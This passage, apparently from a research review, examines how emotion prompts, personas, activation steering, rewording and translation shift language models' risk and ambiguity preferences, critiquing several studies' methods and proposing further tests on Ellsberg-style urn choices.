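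Their coin flips with gains and losses are better evidence. With the fear prompt, Qwen3-4B rejected every flip, including an even chance of winning $14 or losing $5. Rejecting that bet makes sense only if a loss counts at least 2.8 times as much as an equal gain. The median ratio in Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 study was 2.25, so the prompted model was more averse to losses than a typical person.

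Steering toward fear had a milder effect. As β increased, the weight on losses rose from about 1 to 1.5 times the weight on gains, and ρ fell from about 0.95 to 0.8. At moderate steering strengths, the model still gambled more often when the gamble was worth more, so its caution looks more like a preference than a blanket refusal would.

Emotions also had more consistent effects on models that reasoned in writing. Without this thinking, a model's choices often shifted in the expected direction but barely depended on the payoffs, whether or not the prompt included an emotion. Thinking therefore made Qwen3-4B better at maximizing expected value, but it also made it easier for prompts to steer the model away from doing so. A developer who turns on thinking to get consistent choices may also make the model more sensitive to the tone of its instructions.

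### Investors, retirees and traders

Some roles have only small effects. Bini and colleagues added a sentence to their prompts telling the model to think of itself as either a rational investor who uses expected utility or a real-world retail investor. The "rational investor" sentence raised the share of rational answers by an average of 4.3 percentage points across twelve models and six preference questions, and the "retail investor" sentence lowered it by 3.9.

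However, the retail investor role didn't clearly make the models answer more like people. The share of human-like answers rose by only 1.5 points, which was not statistically significant. Some answers that had been rational seem to have become neither rational nor typical of people.

The researchers report the effect of the roles only as averages across questions, not separately for the urn question, the only one with unknown odds. The averages give a rough idea of how much the urn answers could have changed. The "rational investor" sentence raised the share of rational answers by about 4.0 points for the three gambles with stated odds, and the averages imply a mean rise of about 4.6 points for the other three questions. If the answers to the two questions about shopping and waiting for money didn't change, the share for the urn question rose by about 14 points, but it may equally not have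 changed at all.

The urn question is also a poor test of this role, because Bini and colleagues label choosing the known urn twice as "human-like" even though a rational investor might do it.

They also investigated how the roles work. The "rational investor" sentence made models 11.4 points more likely to label their reasoning as analytical and 6.6 points more likely to report high confidence. Once the researchers controlled for these two answers, the role's effect on rational choices almost disappeared, so they conclude that the role works through confidence and the type of reasoning.

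This is doubtful because the models wrote their choice before either of these answers, so neither answer can have influenced it. A model playing a rational investor may describe its reasoning as analytical simply because a rational investor would.

Wang and colleagues found much larger effects with roles that specify an attitude to risk. The cautious roles included a retiree on a fixed income and a parent saving for a child's education. The aggressive ones included a venture capitalist and a trader from the online forum WallStreetBets who is "completely unfazed by volatility or total loss". Each model then took the 13-question test of financial risk tolerance. The lowest possible score is 13, and a score of 33 or more counts as high.

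| Model | Cautious roles | Aggressive roles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 21.4 | 31.2 | 9.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 14.7 | 42.2 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 17.9 | 38.2 | 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 15.9 | 44.6 | 28.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.0 | 33.3 | 8.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 21.5 | 31.4 | 9.9 |

In both families, the prompts shifted the instruction-tuned model's scores more than the base model's. Instruction tuning changed the scores under a neutral prompt by only a few points, so its main effect on this test was to make the models more responsive to prompts, as one would expect from training them to follow instructions.

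Noise may explain some of the difference, though. Random answers pull a score toward the middle of the scale under any role. If base Llama played each role as well as the instruction-tuned version on half the questions and answered the rest at random, the gap between its cautious and aggressive scores would be about 14 points instead of 27.5. Base models are also less consistent when choosing between gambles, which makes this explanation plausible.

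Not all post-training has this effect. The mathematics model moved less than base Qwen, and the distilled reasoning model moved about as little as base Llama. The second result seems to conflict with Tak and colleagues' finding that thinking makes emotional prompts more effective, but Wang and colleagues' 50-token limit gave the distilled model little chance to reason about its role.

The instruction-tuned Llama's cautious score of 14.7 is less than two points above the minimum, so it must have picked the safest answer to almost every question. Wang and colleagues didn't give the test to real retirees or traders, so it is unclear how realistic the scores are. But retirees differ from one another, so their average is unlikely to be so close to the bottom of the scale. The model seems to be playing a stereotype of a cautious person, which is more or less what it was prompted to do. One prompt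 even had it choose what it would recommend to a client who "cannot afford to lose money", which makes the answer advice rather than a preference.

An aggressive role can also bring a model closer to maximizing expected value, so a higher score on the test doesn't mean the model is less rational. One question offers a choice between $1,000 for certain, a 50% chance of $5,000, a 25% chance of $10,000 and a 5% chance of $100,000. Their expected values are $1,000, $2,500, $2,500 and $5,000, so the reckless trader and the expected-value maximizer both choose the last one.

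### Personality traits

A prompt that describes a personality instead of an attitude to risk is a harder test, because the model has to work out how the personality would affect its choices. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (Hartley, Hamill and colleagues, 2025) used prompts based on the "Big Five", the traits that psychologists most often use to describe personality: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each prompt described one trait with a list of adjectives and set its strength with words such as "very" or "extremely". To make GPT-4o less conscientious, for example, the researchers described it as "very messy, very irresponsible, very lazy".

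They then showed the model gambles with stated odds and asked for the smallest sum it would accept instead of each one. Without a personality prompt, GPT-4o's answers almost matched the gambles' expected values. The researchers fitted a formula to the answers it gave with a personality prompt, to estimate how willing it was to take risks for gains and how much more weight it gave to losses than to gains. The table shows each estimate's correlation with the strength of the trait, along with Hartley and colleagues' summary of research on people.

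| Trait | Risk-taking for gains (GPT-4o) | Loss aversion (GPT-4o) | People with more of the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.63 | −0.55 | Take more risks |
| Extraversion | 0.28 | −0.46 | Take more risks |
| Conscientiousness | −0.25 (not significant) | −0.30 | Tend to take fewer risks and react strongly to losses |
| Agreeableness | 0.04 (not significant) | −0.68 | Take fewer risks |
| Neuroticism | 0.01 (not significant) | 0.37 | Take fewer risks |

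Hartley and colleagues emphasize that openness has the strongest link to risk-taking in both GPT-4o and people. GPT-4o resembles people less on loss aversion. The strongest correlation in the table is for agreeableness, but a more agreeable GPT-4o was less averse to losses, whereas agreeable people tend to be more cautious. The correlation for conscientiousness is also in the opposite direction from that seen in people.

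More open people take more risks to win money but fewer risks to avoid losing it, and GPT-4o did the same when given a more open persona. A stereotype of open people as risk-takers would not predict that they take fewer risks to avoid losses.

But there may be a simpler explanation, since both changes brought GPT-4o's valuations closer to expected value, where they were without a personality prompt. The adjectives that psychologists use for the Big Five include "intelligent" and "unintelligent", a pair that usually belongs to openness. The prompts for low openness may have made GPT-4o play someone who is bad at calculating, while those for high openness let it calculate as usual. This would also explain why no personality prompt made GPT-4o value a gamble for gains at more than its expected value.

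The older GPT-4 Turbo did the opposite, taking fewer risks for gains as openness increased. Its answers followed the human pattern when only the strength of the adjectives changed, but not when the prompt switched to the opposite adjectives, such as from "socially conservative" to "socially progressive". The model seems to have responded to particular words rather than to a general idea of openness.

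How researchers ask about a gamble also affects how extreme a persona looks. Hartley and colleagues tried an earlier method that has the model accept or reject each sum on a list, and models with a personality prompt often accepted or rejected every sum. Asking for a sum directly produced graded answers. Tak and colleagues' fear prompt might also have looked less extreme if they had asked Qwen3-4B to name a price.

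All of these gambles had stated odds. For unknown odds, researchers could get similarly graded answers by measuring matching probabilities.

### Changed preferences or role-play?

These shifts could mean that a prompt changes the model's preferences, or that the model infers what the user wants to see and acts it out. For persona prompts, Tak and colleagues published reasoning traces that support the second explanation. In one, Qwen3-8B first writes that the user wants it "to pretend to be a human experiencing fear", then considers what a frightened person would do.

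The clearest case is a moral question in which option A saves one life for certain, while option B has a 25% chance of saving five lives and a 75% chance of saving three. B saves more lives whatever happens, so even the most cautious chooser should take it. Qwen3-4B, told to act afraid, calculated that B saves 3.5 lives on average and noted that B was probably the correct answer, but chose A because a frightened person would prefer certainty.

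Even extreme risk aversion would not justify that choice, because the uncertain option could not turn out worse. The model applied the rule that frightened people avoid uncertainty, while keeping track of what it would otherwise have answered, as an actor does. A changed preference is therefore a poor explanation for the choice, though this is only one trace, and a written chain of thought may not reveal everything that influences an answer.

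Activation steering is harder to dismiss as role-play, because the model isn't told to pretend. The steered models' published traces don't mention any request to pretend, and Tak and colleagues describe their tone as emotional. They also steered only the chain of thought, not the final answer. In tests with stated odds, this changed Qwen3-4B's choices about as much as steering everything, so the effect comes largely through the reasoning.

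However, the researchers found the steering directions by comparing emotional and neutral texts, so steering may just make the model write like an emotional person and then choose whatever fits that text. The directions may also not match the intended emotions. Steering toward anger made Qwen3-4B recommend more public assistance for people in financial hardship, whereas angry people recommend less. Tak and colleagues suspect that the direction mixes anger with moral outrage. The "sadness" direction that reduced the preference for the known urn could be a similar mixture.

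One could object that the distinction doesn't matter. Economists usually infer preferences from choices, and a trading agent that acts afraid will pass up good bets whatever the reason. A model's ordinary behaviour may also be a kind of role, since post-training teaches it to play a helpful assistant. On this view, a persona prompt replaces one character with another, and neither has the model's "real" preferences.

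The objection has some force, but the distinction still matters for predicting what a model will do next. A preference should carry over to new bets in a coherent way, while role-play depends on what the model thinks the role requires. Several experiments with unknown odds could help to tell them apart:

- **Worse known odds.** A cautious person should give up the known urn once its odds are bad enough. A model that still chooses it when only 5 of its 50 balls are red is probably following a rule that cautious people choose whatever is known.
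- **Unlikely gains.** A model playing a typical investor should prefer unknown odds on long shots if it captures how people choose, but not if it relies on the idea that investors dislike uncertainty.
- **Emotion without instructions.** The prompt could include a sad story before an unrelated bet, without asking the model to pretend anything. In people, moods affect judgments more when the source of the mood is not obvious. A similar effect in a model could not come from an instruction to act sad.
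- **Internal states.** Researchers could check whether a sadness prompt moves the model's internal state in the same direction as steering does. If it does, they could subtract that direction while the prompt is in place. If the urn choices then returned to normal, the prompt and the steering would probably be working in the same way, even though they had opposite effects on Qwen3-4B's choices.

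## Tests of stability under rewording and change of setting

A persona prompt gives a model a reason to choose differently, but swapping two options or writing "likely" instead of "75%" gives it little or no reason to. If a model has an ambiguity attitude of its own, its choices should stay the same after such changes. Most tests so far state the odds, so they concern risk rather than ambiguity. The others leave the odds partly unknown by replacing them with past payoffs, vague words or simulated jobs such as flying a drone.

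### Order, gains and losses

Ge and colleagues scored models on how much their choices depended on presentation. Let p be the share of a model's ten answers that pick a particular gamble. The order-consistency score is

1 − average of (highest p − lowest p)

where the two values of p come from the two orders of the same question. A model that picks a gamble nine times out of ten when it comes first and three times when it comes second scores 0.4 on that question. A model that always picks the first option scores 0.

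The reasoning models hardly reacted to order and scored close to 1. The conversational models reacted strongly, more than people did. Olmo 3 Instruct, which mostly followed the order of the options when choosing between urns, is also a conversational model.

Some of the difference may be noise. A model that tossed a fair coin for every answer would score only about 0.82, because two sets of ten tosses rarely contain the same number of heads. This noise lowers the scores of indecisive models most, and the conversational models were generally less decisive. The human score also overstates people's stability because it pools 360 participants, so those drawn to the first option offset those drawn to the second.

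For gains and losses, the score is

1 − average of |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|

An agent that maximizes expected payoff prefers an 80% chance of winning $5,000 to a certain $3,500. When the same amounts are losses, it prefers the certain loss of $3,500, so its preference flips and it scores 1. People often do the opposite, taking the sure gain and gambling to avoid the sure loss, and they also score 1. A cautious chooser who takes the certain amount both times scores 0.

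The score therefore measures whether a preference reverses, so a steady dislike of risk counts as complete inconsistency. Ge and colleagues were surprised that people reacted less to gains and losses than conversational models did, but the result is less surprising given how the score is defined. A conversational model with a low score may have no stable preference, or it may always choose the safe option.

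Trivial rewording has less effect on the models' choices. The researchers gave eight models three different opening phrases, such as "Here are" and "Please consider". The reasoning models' choices still had an average correlation of 0.91 with one another and only 0.31 with those of the conversational models.

### Odds shown as past outcomes

Choices also changed when Ge and colleagues showed past payoffs instead of percentages, an effect they call the *description-history gap*. The idea comes from research on people, who often choose differently when they learn the odds by sampling a gamble than when they read them.

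If the true chance of winning is 33%, the share of wins in 20 draws has a standard error of √(0.33 × 0.67 / 20), or about 10 percentage points. A chooser who sees only those draws can't rule out a true chance of 20% or 50%. Of the large experiments, this one therefore comes closest to testing ambiguity.

Ge and colleagues fitted a formula to the choices, and its decisiveness parameter is one measure of the gap. A model with a value of zero picks at random, and the highest value they allowed was 1,000. The table shows the estimates for gains.

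| Chooser | Type | Odds stated | Past payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Reasoning | 1,000 | 460 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 832 | 1,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 815 | 147 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Conversational | 221 | 4.8 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Conversational | 181 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Conversational | 27 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | Conversational | 205 | 0.01 |
| People | – | 96 | 7 |

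Suppose the largest payoff, $5,000, has a utility of 1 and utility is roughly proportional to money. The 80% chance of $5,000 is then worth 0.1 more than the certain $3,500. A chooser with a decisiveness of 147 takes the better bet almost every time, while one with 4.8 takes it about 62% of the time. The drop in decisiveness therefore affects this choice a lot for Claude Haiku 4.5 but little for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The individual estimates are rough, but the contrast between the groups is large enough that this matters little.

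Most of the smaller open reasoning models also had a large gap, perhaps because small models take longer to learn to use a history of payoffs. For Olmo 3's 7B thinking version, the first stage of post-training was enough for a perfect fit with stated odds. With past payoffs, however, the correlation between predicted and actual choices was 0.61 after that stage, 0.96 after the second and 1.00 at the end. The 32B version had already reached 0.95 after the first stage.

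By contrast, people's choices moved closer to maximizing expected payoff when they saw histories. Ge and colleagues warn in their slides on the study that a benchmark with only stated probabilities may overstate how rational models are, and the results support this warning for conversational models.

The gap could be a reaction to ambiguity or just difficulty averaging a list of numbers. The frontier conversational models strayed further from expected payoff with 20 outcomes than with 100, which counts against poor arithmetic because a longer list is harder to average. But short histories are also more misleading. For the pair of gambles worth $33.00 and $32.64, a record of 20 outcomes favours the worse gamble almost half the time, so a model that sensibly follows the record can look irrational when judged by the true odds.

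One pair in the data, a certain $3,500 against an 80% gamble, could help distinguish dislike of ambiguity from dislike of risk. The history of the certain option repeats the same number, while the history of the gamble mixes outcomes and leaves the true odds in doubt. A chooser who dislikes ambiguity therefore has a reason to avoid the gamble more when the record is short, while one who dislikes only risk has no particular reason to do so. Ge and colleagues report the three pairs together, so the published results don't settle the question, but a separate analysis of this pair might.

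### Odds in words

Outside experiments, people often express odds in words. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested how models respond to 14 such phrases. One option stated the chance of winning $100 as a percentage, and the other described its chance with a phrase such as "likely". The study raised the percentage from 5% to 95% in steps of 10 points, asked each question 256 times, and found the percentage at which a model chose each option half the time.

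The paper interprets this point as the model's reading of the phrase. The point is also a matching probability, which makes the experiment more relevant to ambiguity than the paper suggests. The table compares three of the seven models with people's usual readings, taken from earlier research.

| Phrase | People's reading | GPT-5-Mini | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95% | Above 95% | Above 95% | 88% |
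| Highly likely | 90% | 71% | 95% | 56% |
| Likely | 80% | 50% | 65% | 42% |
| Somewhat likely | 70% | 45% | 46% | 37% |
| Uncertain | 50% | Below 5% | Below 5% | 35% |
| Somewhat unlikely | 30% | Below 5% | 22% | 34% |
| Unlikely | 25% | Below 5% | Below 5% | 33% |

"Uncertain" comes closest of these words to describing Ellsberg's unknown urn, and GPT-5-Mini preferred even a 5% chance to it. That could be ambiguity aversion, or the model could be interpreting "uncertain to win" as a sign of poor odds.

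Pairs of opposite phrases help to separate the two. People read "somewhat likely" as 70% and "somewhat unlikely" as 30%, which add up to 100%, so an ambiguity-neutral chooser's matching probabilities for the two phrases should too. The published figures add up to less than 100% for all seven models, including 49% for GPT-5-Mini, 68% for Qwen2.5-32B and 70% for Llama. The figures for "very likely" and "very unlikely" also add up to less than 100% for all seven.

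The results all look like ambiguity aversion, but option order is a serious confound. The prompt template puts the stated chance first, so a tendency to pick the first option would lower every matching probability. Most of the models also had to answer without reasoning, and the prompts for GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash allowed reasoning but prohibited expected-value calculations. The test is worth repeating with the options in both orders, which would take little effort.

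The models also differ in how their matching probabilities vary across the likelihood phrases. Llama's change little from "unlikely" to "somewhat likely", and it values unlikely wins more highly than people's readings of the phrases would justify. That resembles the human tendency to treat unknown chances as closer to fifty-fifty than they are. GPT-5-Mini treats wins described as "uncertain" or less likely as nearly worthless, which looks more like general caution.

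In the human experiment in *Words or Numbers?*, 200 people from the UK named the lowest price at which they would sell lottery tickets with a prize of 200 pence. Some saw the chance of winning as a number and others as a phrase. Participants priced a "likely" ticket about 23 pence lower than a 75% ticket, and one "about as likely as not" to win about 14 pence lower than a 50% ticket. There was no clear difference for unlikely wins.

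Misreading can't explain much of this, because these figures give weight only to people who later translated the phrase into roughly the intended number. The researchers attribute the lower prices to ambiguity aversion, which fits people's tendency to avoid unknown odds when a gain is likely. Misreading could still explain the models' results, because nobody asked GPT-5-Mini to translate "likely" into a number.

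When Wang, Lin and colleagues then replaced the percentages in a set of gambles with phrases chosen to match them, their estimates of the models' preferences changed. For Qwen2.5-32B, the weight on losses relative to gains was 1.21 with percentages and between 0.95 and 2.01 with phrases. They conclude that models' preferences differ when equivalent odds are expressed in different forms.

This part of the study is less convincing, because the gambles were not really equivalent. For Qwen2.5-32B, a 10% chance became "somewhat likely" and the remaining 90% became "almost certain". No gamble can be somewhat likely to pay one amount and almost certain to pay a different one, so the model may have been reacting to a description that made no sense.

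### Another language, another story

Translating a gamble can change a model's choices even though the odds stay the same. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and o1-mini play survey respondents with a given age, gender, education, income and city. The models chose between gambles with stated odds, in English or Chinese.

In the survey from Nanjing, the safer gamble paid 2 or 1.6 and the riskier one 3.85 or 0.1. The chance of the higher amount rose from 10% to 100% over ten questions. Someone maximizing expected value would switch to the riskier gamble once the chance reached 50%, and the real respondents' average risk aversion implies the same switching point. GPT-4o's estimated risk aversion implies switching at 60% in English and 80% in Chinese, while o1-mini's implies switching at 60% in both languages.

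GPT-4o's answers for Hong Kong respondents were almost equally cautious in both languages, so the language effect is not general even for that model. Song and colleagues suggest that models trained mostly on English miss cultural cues in Chinese. Because the prompts asked for role-play, the Chinese version may also have evoked a different stereotype of the respondent.

Payne translated a border dispute into French and found a shift toward risk. When the story emphasised an opportunity to gain territory, the share of safe choices fell from 67.5% in English to 40% in French. When the story emphasised a threat, the share stayed at about 25%. This is only one translation, so a few word choices could account for the shift.

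The story's plot had larger effects. The table shows how often the five models, taken together, chose the certain half-point over the two riskier options with the same expected value.

| Story | Told as an opportunity | Told as a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 88.8% | 8.0% |
| Border dispute | 67.5% | 25.2% |
| Company merger | 62.4% | 65.6% |
| Career change | 41.6% | 87.2% |

People are thought to take more risk when they face losses. The models also took more risk when facing losses in the championship game and the border dispute, but took less in the career story. Payne concludes that the models have learned human biases along with the language of each kind of situation.

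A simpler explanation, which requires no bias, is that the stories changed the models' objectives. In the championship game, the scores are level at the start of the "opportunity" version, but in the "threat" version the team trails by 15 points with two minutes left. Half a point matters a lot in the first case and not at all in the second, so the trailing coach should gamble. In the career story, the threat is an industry with widespread layoffs, where a guaranteed job is especially valuable.

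Payne's strongest evidence for the role of language is that the difference between gains and losses disappeared when two of the models saw the same options in mathematical notation. But the mathematical prompt also defined the value of an outcome as its number of points and included an instruction to choose the action with the highest expected value. Together these amount to an instruction to be risk-neutral, which the stories did not contain. A fairer comparison would leave out the definition or add it to the stories.

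### From drones to hospitals

A stable attitude should also carry over from one kind of task to another. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, tested six models and 100 people on flying a drone in uncertain wind, judging the urgency of patients' conditions and investing money. These tasks mix risk with ambiguity because the information was incomplete and arrived in stages, and none offers a choice between known and unknown odds.

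In each task, the model rated the danger and then chose one of five actions, from cautious to aggressive. The researchers fitted a curve to show how the choice depended on the rating. They used its average height to measure risk attitude and its slope to measure sensitivity, which is how much the choice changes as the perceived danger grows.

The models ranked in the same order of boldness in the medical and financial tasks. The order was also the same in the drone task, except that Grok 4 went from the most cautious of the six to the most aggressive. The models' ranking by sensitivity changed across tasks. People who bet on the weather in Henkel's study similarly showed stable aversion but variable sensitivity.

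Sun and colleagues report that the models rank in the same order on all three tasks once Grok 4 is excluded. Dropping the one model that doesn't fit is an obvious worry, since with all six models the rank correlation between the drone task and either of the others is only 0.33. Still, chance is a poor explanation for the agreement among the other five. If the rankings were random, the probability that five given models would fall in the same order on all three tasks would be 1 in 14,400. Even allowing for the choice of which model to drop, it would be below 1 in 2,000.

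The bigger problem is that the measure compares each action with the model's own danger rating. Suppose two models choose the same action in the same situation, but one rates the danger at 0.8 and the other at 0.5. The first will look bolder, even though the two differ only in how they use the scale. A habit of giving high ratings could easily carry over from the drone scenarios to the patient scenarios, which would make the ranking stable even if the models' attitudes to risk were not. Comparing the models' actions directly in identical situations would show how much of the ranking holds without the ratings.

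### A trait or a product of the prompt?

Sun and colleagues write of stable "risk personalities", while Payne argues that the language of the story mostly determines the models' choices. The two positions are more compatible than they sound, because the models' ranking by risk-taking can stay the same through large changes in behaviour, as long as all the models change together.

In Payne's study, telling the championship story as a threat raised risk-taking in all five models, by 1.4 to 1.84 points out of a possible 2. Telling the career story as a threat lowered it in all five, by 0.37 to 0.6 points. The effect varied far less between models than between stories.

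So the case for treating ambiguity attitude as a trait is strongest for choosing between models for one job, and weakest for predicting what a given model will do in a new situation. This fits with Fish and colleagues' finding that choices between gambles did not predict advice on everyday dilemmas, and with how easily a sentence about a retiree or a trader changes a model's answers.

There is still little evidence that ambiguity attitudes are a stable trait of language models. Showing that they are would require measuring the same models' attitudes in at least two settings, which none of these studies did. The sums of matching probabilities for opposite phrases are suggestive, but they come from a single prompt format.

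### Rewordings to try on the urns

None of the three papers on urn choices tried the larger changes in presentation that moved models' choices elsewhere.

The most informative test would show the model a history of draws from the unknown urn. The prompt could show 20 draws with replacement, half of them red, and then 100 draws, again half red. A chooser with symmetric beliefs should put the chance of red at one half in both cases, and also with no draws, so only the amount of evidence changes. If a model's matching probability rose toward one half as the number of draws grew, missing information would be the likely reason for its aversion. If it stayed low after 100 draws, the label "unknown" would be a more likely reason.

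The test could also frame the bet as a loss while keeping the final amounts the same. Instead of winning $30 if the ball was red, the model would start with $30 and lose it if the ball was black. A model that still chose the known urn would be showing general caution rather than the human fourfold pattern.

Translating the urn prompt would be an even easier test to run. If a model avoided the unknown urn in English but not in Chinese, it would be hard to say that the model has a single ambiguity attitude.

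Stories need more care because a model may already have beliefs about the events in them. If one medical treatment works for half of patients and another has no record, a model may avoid the second because new treatments often fail. That would be pessimism rather than ambiguity aversion. Measuring the model's matching probabilities for both a bet that the new treatment works and a bet that it doesn't would distinguish the two.
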